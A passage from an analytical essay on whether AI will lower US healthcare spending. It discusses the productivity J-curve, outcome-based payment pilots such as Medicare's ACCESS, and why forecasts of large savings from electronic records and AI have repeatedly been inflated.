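These findings apply to AI that diagnoses patients or recommends treatment, but they apply poorly to AI scribes and billing software, which don't give doctors new treatments to offer.

Efficiency gains may now be more likely to lower spending than they were in the past. Cutler and Klarnet argue that the first treatment for a disease usually adds spending, while later treatments often replace it and can cost less. Many diseases got their first expensive treatments between the 1960s and the 1990s, and more of them now have cheaper, later ones. For example, fewer people now go to hospital with heart attacks, heart failure and strokes, largely because of preventive drugs. This accounts for 11% of the slowdown in Medicare spending. If the pattern continues, AI that gets those drugs to more people could save money, but AI that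 finds untreated diseases would probably add to spending at first.

### The productivity J-curve

The best reply to these explanations is that large gains take time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve" for major technologies, in which measured productivity falls or stagnates before it rises. Organisations first have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and rebuild processes. This work costs money immediately, but official statistics mostly don't count what it produces. Factories that switched from steam to electric motors gained little for decades, until owners rearranged the machines.

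PHTI says healthcare providers have to decide when AI may act alone, who supervises it and how staff work with it. Borzekowski's study of hospital computing provides some evidence that gains can arrive late.

Delay is a poor excuse for computer-aided detection, though, since the results were no better once radiologists had a year's practice with it.

Mehmet Oz forecasts that AI will raise healthcare costs before lowering them, and according to Hughes, he attributes the rise to more effective billing. That makes the forecast different from a J-curve, where the early costs come from reorganisation and fade once the work is done, because a hospital that gets better at billing has no reason to stop. Paul Markovich, who runs the parent company of Blue Shield of California, also expects AI to remove many administrative costs eventually, he told Axios in *How AI is making health care even less affordable*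 (2026). For that to happen, either hospitals or insurers would have to stop responding to the other's software.

The J-curve is also a theory about productivity, not about who gets the money. To tell delay from failure, researchers would have to follow both providers' costs and insurers' payments for years. Compared with similar hospitals without the software, they might find:

| | Hospital's cost per patient, years 1–2 | Hospital's cost per patient, years 6–10 | Insurers' payments per patient, years 6–10 |
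|---|---|---|---|
| Savings arrive late | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| The hospital keeps the gain | Higher | Lower | Same or higher |
| The software saves nothing | Higher | Same or higher | Same or higher |

The first two years look identical in all three cases, so disappointing early results can't show which one applies. But researchers can already check whether hospitals are redesigning their work. If a hospital buys licences and changes nothing else, the J-curve gives no reason to expect a gain later. Researchers would need to define "redesign" before looking at the costs, as with RAND's condition that hospitals use electronic records effectively.

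### AI that treats patients by itself

Most of the AI described so far helps clinicians, so their time still limits how much care they can give. AI that worked alone could remove that limit. It would also weaken Baumol's argument, because treating another patient would take computing rather than labour.

PHTI uses high blood pressure as its example. Fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control. Today a clinician usually reviews a patient's readings and adjusts the drugs during a visit. Assistive AI would monitor the readings between visits and draft a change for the clinician to approve. Autonomous AI would make most changes itself.

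Evidence for the autonomous version is still limited. Blood pressure fell over 24 weeks in a pilot of an autonomous coaching programme, but the pilot had no control group.

Anderson and colleagues point out a danger in paying per service for software that provides care. The supply of clinicians has always limited how much care providers can bill for, but software has no such limit. If 1,000 patients each have four visits a year at $120 per visit, the total is $480,000. If software replaces those visits and reviews each patient's readings every week for $10, each review costs a twelfth as much as a visit, but the total rises to $520,000. Under a fixed annual payment of $180 per patient, the same care would cost $180,000.

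Pearson told Shryock that "technology doesn't need a living wage," but the payer benefits only if the price reflects that. Anderson and colleagues warn that vendors tend to charge providers more when Medicare pays more, so a generous Medicare rate can lead to high software prices.

### The 2026 debate over payment

*Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, by Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, reaches a pessimistic conclusion about costs after considering drug development, remote monitoring, chronic care, decision support and office work. They call the article a thought exercise, and it doesn't measure AI's effect on spending. Still, Bob Kocher is a partner at the venture capital firm Venrock, so he isn't an obvious opponent of new technology. He told Axios that American healthcare is already "super efficient" at producing fee-for-service care and coding, and that AI will probably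 increase both.

Neprash is less sure. She told the conference covered by AJMC that nobody yet knows how AI will affect total spending, and that anyone who calls the answer obvious is "lying to you."

PHTI's July report proposes paying for results. Prices would start high enough to encourage adoption, then fall as use grew and costs dropped. Payers would also withhold some of the payment until patients improved. The plan is sensible, but payers may find it hard to cut prices once companies depend on the income, just as they found it hard to stop paying for computer-aided detection.

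PHTI's October report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare* (title from Pennic, 2026: *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*), also covers other barriers. According to Owens, it finds that standards of evidence, outcome measures and monitoring are underdeveloped, so buyers can't tell which clinical tools work. Administrative AI faces fewer obstacles because, in Pearson's words, such tools "are not regulated, and they can make money."

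Medicare's ten-year ACCESS pilot, which covers chronic pain and depression among other conditions, is the most concrete test so far of paying for results. Companies get half of a fixed payment upfront and the rest only if patients meet health goals. If the upfront half is $7.50 a month, the full payment is $180 a year, so Medicare breaks even if the service prevents an average of 1.5 visits per patient each year, at $120 a visit.

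Participants can't collect other Medicare payments for the patients they enrol. This rule stops them from billing for visits on top of the fixed payment, but it also keeps out most traditional providers, who would have to give up their usual fees.

Even if Medicare pays for results, it would still have to compare enrolled patients with similar patients elsewhere, because it could otherwise end up paying for regression to the mean. It would also have to count all their spending, not just the ACCESS payments.

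*Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Medicare published a plan for clinical AI in November that includes more payment for outcomes, and that the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. ACCESS will be harder to use there than for a single condition, because primary care patients often have several illnesses and doctors, which makes it difficult to tell who produced an improvement.

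The same month, Medicare also recognised software as a medical service for payment purposes. Anderson and colleagues had warned that a programme like ACCESS can't work alongside fee-for-service payments that offer as much money for similar services with less accountability. If the new rules let companies earn more by billing for each service than they would from ACCESS, many will presumably bill that way instead.

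## Why forecasts of large savings keep being made

People kept forecasting large savings even after electronic records and computer-aided detection produced disappointing results. The five forecasts below span twenty years and several technologies, and none started from savings measured at a typical hospital.

| | Hillestad and colleagues, for RAND | Accenture | Sahni and colleagues | Tony Blair Institute | UK government, on Copilot |
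|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2005 | 2017 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Forecast | $81 billion a year | $150 billion a year | $200–360 billion a year | £34 billion a year across the public sector | 400,000 staff hours a month |
| Sponsor or publisher | Five companies, two of which sold record systems | A consultancy | Three McKinsey consultants and a Harvard economist | A think tank | The government |
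| Horizon | 15 years | 9 years | 5 years | About 10 years | Full roll-out, no date |
| Adoption | 90% | Not stated | Full | Wide use, followed by staff cuts | Full |
| Source of the percentages | Favourable published studies | Experts, market trends and studies, with no formula | Mostly the researchers' experience | Estimates of which tasks AI could do | Mostly a fixed time per meeting and email |
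| Costs | Systems, about $8 billion a year, not subtracted | AI not subtracted | One-time costs of $200–540 billion left out | Described as net; redundancies about £24 billion | Licences not subtracted |
| Later check | Reassessed in 2013, without a dollar figure | Parts only, such as AI scribes | Due in 2028 | Not yet due | Too early |

### The formula behind the totals

Most of the money forecasts amount to the same multiplication, which the forecaster usually applies to each use of the technology before adding up the results:

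$$\text{potential saving} = \text{spending} \times \text{share that is avoidable} \times \text{adoption}.$$

Healthcare spending is so large that a small percentage of it is an enormous sum, and a saving stated as a small percentage sounds easy to achieve. Hillestad told the Senate that a saving of $80 billion was only 4% of the $2 trillion that Americans then spent on healthcare.

Small changes in the assumptions also matter more than they seem to, because the errors multiply. In this invented example, a second forecaster is somewhat more cautious about each factor:

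| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that AI can affect | $5 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Share that is avoidable | 8% | 5% |
| Adoption | 90% | 60% |
| Potential saving | $360 billion | $90 billion |

The second forecaster leaves out spending that AI hardly affects, includes hospitals where the software had no effect, and expects some providers never to buy it. Each of these changes lowers the estimated savings by at most 40%, but together they lower it by 75%. If providers keep half of what remains, payers save $45 billion.

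Adoption also can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster who assumes 90% can underestimate it by at most 10 percentage points but overestimate it by up to 90. This pushes the estimate upwards even if the forecaster is honest.

Comparisons with other industries can make a large forecast, such as savings of $77 billion a year, seem cautious. Hillestad and colleagues calculated that healthcare would spend $346 billion a year less if computing raised its productivity as much as it had in retail and wholesale, and $813 billion less at half the rate of telecommunications. But they also wrote that healthcare mostly lacked the conditions behind the other industries' gains, such as strong competition on cost and quality, so the comparison is little help in judging whether $77 billion was realistic.

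### Sponsors and buyers

Companies that sell technology or advice have a reason to want large forecasts, and such companies were involved in all three American ones. Their involvement suggests that commercial interests may have raised the estimates, but it doesn't show that they did, because a forecaster with no sponsor could have made the same choices.

Sponsors probably have more influence over which forecasts people hear about than over the estimates themselves. Suppose the true potential saving is $50 billion a year, and ten honest teams produce estimates between $10 billion and $150 billion. A vendor will put the $150 billion in its sales presentation, and a journalist will find it more newsworthy than the $10 billion. The public then sees a forecast three times the true figure without anyone having exaggerated.

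Politicians also want savings, because savings help to pay for other promises. In May 2007 the Harvard professors David Cutler, David Blumenthal and Jeffrey Liebman wrote a policy memo for Barack Obama's presidential campaign. The memo forecast savings of more than $200 billion a year, including RAND's $77 billion from computerised records, according to Harvard Magazine's *Obama's Harvard Health Plan*. Cutler later co-wrote the 2023 estimate of savings from AI. He has argued for large savings for so many years that he probably believes in them, which is a reason not to attribute every such forecast to a sales motive.

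### The sociology of expectations

Some sociologists study the effects of technological promises before anyone knows whether they will come true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is an example of this work. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers in this field founded in 2002, observes that early hype is often far out of proportion to the eventual results.

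In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose looking "at" the future instead of "into" it, that is, studying expectations instead of making predictions. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and policymakers and held focus groups with the public about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. They draw on Harro van Lente, who argued that technological promises can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions." Developers of a new technology need money and supporters before they have results, and promises help attract both.

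RAND's forecast fits this account well. Kellermann and Jones describe the 2005 paper as one of its journal's "best sellers" and say that it "helped energize federal efforts" to promote electronic records. Congress then subsidised the records and vendors' sales grew, so the vendors benefited from the forecast whether or not healthcare became cheaper.

The theory explains what promises do better than it identifies which ones are too large, because promoters of technologies that succeeded also needed money and allies. Brown and Michael's idea that people further from the research tend to play down its uncertainty is easier to test.

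In the 2008 campaign, for example, Obama said he would lower premiums by up to $2,500 for a typical family by the end of his first term, partly through electronic records. Henig and Robertson (2008) reported in *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'*, for FactCheck.org, that Hillestad, who had led the RAND study, was "not real confident" that 90% of providers would have such records even by 2019. This is only one case, and a candidate has other reasons to sound certain.

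### Optimism and misrepresentation

The strongest statistical evidence on bad forecasts comes from construction. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* draws on 70 years of cost data from transport projects and distinguishes two main causes of error. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to expect things to go well, while strategic misrepresentation is deliberately making a project look better to get it approved.

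*Misrepresentation drives projects*, an article in the construction magazine ENR, reports that researchers tested technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for forecasting errors and found that the political one fitted best. One traffic forecaster described how ministers press advisers, who press consultants, until the forecasts get "talked up." The errors had also persisted for 70 years, and honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes in that time.

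The evidence on benefits, which matter more for healthcare savings, is more mixed. ENR's *Study* reports that benefits fell short of forecasts by an average of 58% for rapid bus lines and 34% for rail, but that forecasts were fairly accurate for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants. The samples were small for most types of project.

Optimism seems a better explanation than deceit for the healthcare forecasts whose methods are public. RAND disclosed that it had set the unfavourable studies aside, which a forecaster trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. Sahni and colleagues published a worked example that anyone could check. Accenture published too little of its method for outsiders to judge. The argument from 70 years of repeated errors is also weaker in healthcare. Forecasters can't learn from their mistakes if nobody measures the savings, so honest optimism could last indefinitely.

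Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which the American Planning Association endorsed in 2005. The forecaster bases the estimate on how similar projects turned out rather than on the details of the new one. If earlier health technologies had delivered 30% of their forecast savings on average, a new forecast of $200 billion would become $60 billion. But nobody has a proper list of earlier forecasts with measured results. A list of only famous disappointments would make the new estimate too low, just as the favourable studies RAND used made its estimate too high.

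### Conditions that get lost in quotation

People drop a forecast's conditions when they quote it, which is easy to show by comparing the quotation with the original. In RAND's case this began with the paper's own subtitle, which gives the savings as "$142–$371 billion." These are two separate savings, though they look like a range. The fifteen-year net saving was $371 billion from hospital systems and $142 billion from systems in physicians' practices, for a total of $513 billion.

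The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called the $77 billion "net savings" and made reaching it within a decade "our goal." But RAND estimated savings of $59 billion in the tenth year, before subtracting the cost of the systems. Even the Congressional Budget Office, RAND's most careful critic, described the roughly $80 billion as net.

Cutler told Henig and Robertson that Obama's campaign calculated its figure of $2,500 in savings per family by dividing its estimate of total savings by the population and multiplying by four. The low end of that estimate was $120 billion, or about $1,600 for a family of four in a country of about 304 million people. Savings of $2,500 per family would require a total of about $190 billion, which is near the top of the campaign's range.

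The total also included savings to government, employers and insurers. Families might eventually have received some of that money through higher wages or lower taxes, but Obama had promised lower premiums.

John Shiels of the Lewin Group, a research firm, raised the same problem with the baseline as the Congressional Budget Office. He said a president could take credit only for speeding up a change that was already under way.

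The 2023 estimate has been treated similarly. GE HealthCare's *I reviewed 160 healthcare AI papers* cites "a 2026 analysis" for savings of $200 billion to $360 billion a year from operational AI, such as scheduling and supply chains. Sahni and colleagues gave the same range in 2023, but they also counted savings from insurers' fraud detection and from preventing medical complications. The old estimate has apparently been given a new date and applied to a narrower set of uses.

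These examples explain how forecasts become more impressive as they spread. They don't explain why the original numbers were high.

### Distant deadlines and the hype cycle

The savings RAND forecast would have reached their full size only after two presidential terms, and those Accenture forecast only after nine years. By then, the people who made or used a forecast have often moved to other jobs. In August 2026, Michael Meucci, chief executive of the health data company Arcadia, wrote in Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI in healthcare* that AI is "inflationary today" and "deflationary tomorrow." He gives no date for the savings, so nobody can check whether they are late.

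There is only weak evidence that long horizons lead forecasters to exaggerate savings. Hospitals do take years to adopt new systems, so a long horizon can be reasonable. The Congressional Budget Office criticised RAND's forecast within three years, and Sahni and colleagues chose a horizon of only five years, which makes their estimate easier to check.

People who expect savings to arrive late sometimes cite the hype cycle, a model from the research and advisory company Gartner. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* describes a trigger that attracts interest, followed by a "Peak of Inflated Expectations," a "Trough of Disillusionment" and, eventually, a "Plateau of Productivity." Gartner says only that a technology "might" reach the plateau, but the familiar curve makes recovery look like the normal next step.

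Most technologies do not follow Gartner's hype cycle, in which excitement gives way to a trough of disappointment and then to widespread use, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. The newspaper followed technologies through years of Gartner's charts, extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany, and found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence. Many others spread without a crash, and six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. On this record, a vendor whose product is in the trough can claim roughly a 40% chance of recovery, which is much less than the curve suggests.

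The test is limited because it depends on where Gartner placed each technology, and a technology that disappears from the charts may just have been renamed. A worse problem with using the model as a guide to savings is that a technology can reach the plateau and still add to spending, as computer-aided detection did.

Gartner placed generative AI past its peak of hype in June 2024, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment*. The technology has improved greatly since then. Gartner now says concerns have shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

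### Targets and predictions

Defenders of large forecasts say critics mistake a target for a prediction. Hillestad and colleagues wrote that their estimates were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen." Such an estimate can be useful even if a government never achieves the full savings. If shorter hospital stays could save ten times as much as fewer paper charts, the government knows where to look first. Rainu Kaushal, a professor of public health, told Henig and Robertson that RAND and the Congressional Budget Office were answering different questions.

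This defence is sound as long as everyone treats the number as a target, but even RAND's own researchers found that difficult. In a 2013 presentation, Kellermann and Jones quoted the words "not predictions" with emphasis, then wrote in their conclusion that "the predictions our RAND colleagues made" had not yet come true.

The word "conservative" causes similar confusion. RAND meant that its estimate was probably below what effective, widespread use could achieve. The Obama campaign's memo said RAND had "conservatively estimated" that investment could save $77 billion, which sounds like a safe minimum. The campaign then counted its savings against the cost of a health plan, which would be $50 billion to $65 billion a year for the government. A government can pay for insurance only with savings that actually occur, so a number used this way has to be a prediction rather than an estimate of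 what is possible.

The Congressional Budget Office pointed to another RAND study that estimated the effect of a policy by comparing continued adoption with adoption sped up by a subsidy. This was much closer to the question Congress had to answer. Hillestad's proposed payment to physicians was worth about $16 billion over fifteen years, or roughly $1 billion a year. The subsidy was small, and a larger one might have achieved more, but the estimate shows how much a technology's potential can differ from the effect of a particular law.

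A savings target should also be testable against results. Kellermann told The New York Times in *Electronic Records Systems Have Not Reduced Health Costs, Report Says* (2013) that the benefits were "unquestionably there for the taking." If that is assumed, no result could show that the target was too high.

### How few organisations measure their returns

Many organisations that buy AI can't tell whether a forecast was right. GE HealthCare cites a Deloitte survey of 180 health system executives in which 51% had not measured their return on AI and 3% reported significant returns. Those who hadn't measured their returns may still have had some, so the other 97% can't all be counted as failures.

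A newer survey by Deloitte (2026) covered 64 chief financial officers, half from insurers and half from health systems. Of those with the widest use of AI, 18% had a mature way of attributing financial results to it, compared with 31% of the others. This gap, which Deloitte emphasizes, could easily be due to chance, because the percentages represent about five of 28 officers and 11 of 36.

Only about a quarter of the finance chiefs could reliably attribute returns to AI, but roughly half expected it to cut costs by at least 5% within two years. Existing measurements are often weak, since 68% of the organisations with the widest use of AI relied mainly on before-and-after comparisons for some projects. Deloitte adds that AI companies increasingly charge by usage, so a tool that saves staff time can still lose money if people use it heavily.

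The problem isn't limited to healthcare. Estiri's commentary for the National Academy of Medicine cites an IBM survey of chief executives, who said that 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected returns over three years. Research on savings is also thin. GE HealthCare describes a 2026 review of AI in radiology that screened 1,879 studies and found 21 with quantifiable economic results. (The article calls this "roughly 1% of the literature," which is a little unfair, because a search of this kind always turns up many studies on other questions.)

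Accenture's *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale into Productivity* (2026) reports that AI could enhance nearly 82% of British working hours, up from 47% two years earlier, but that the gains "are not yet visible in productivity data." Of the 510 business leaders it surveyed across many industries in the UK and Ireland, 46% said AI had made little difference to profit and loss. Accenture says earlier technologies also took time to show results, which is similar to the J-curve argument. It also says its estimates are scenarios showing "potential value under stated assumptions," a clearer warning than it gave in 2017.

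Accenture expects AI to create more than twice as much value through extra revenue as through lower costs. When a hospital earns extra revenue, patients and insurers spend more.
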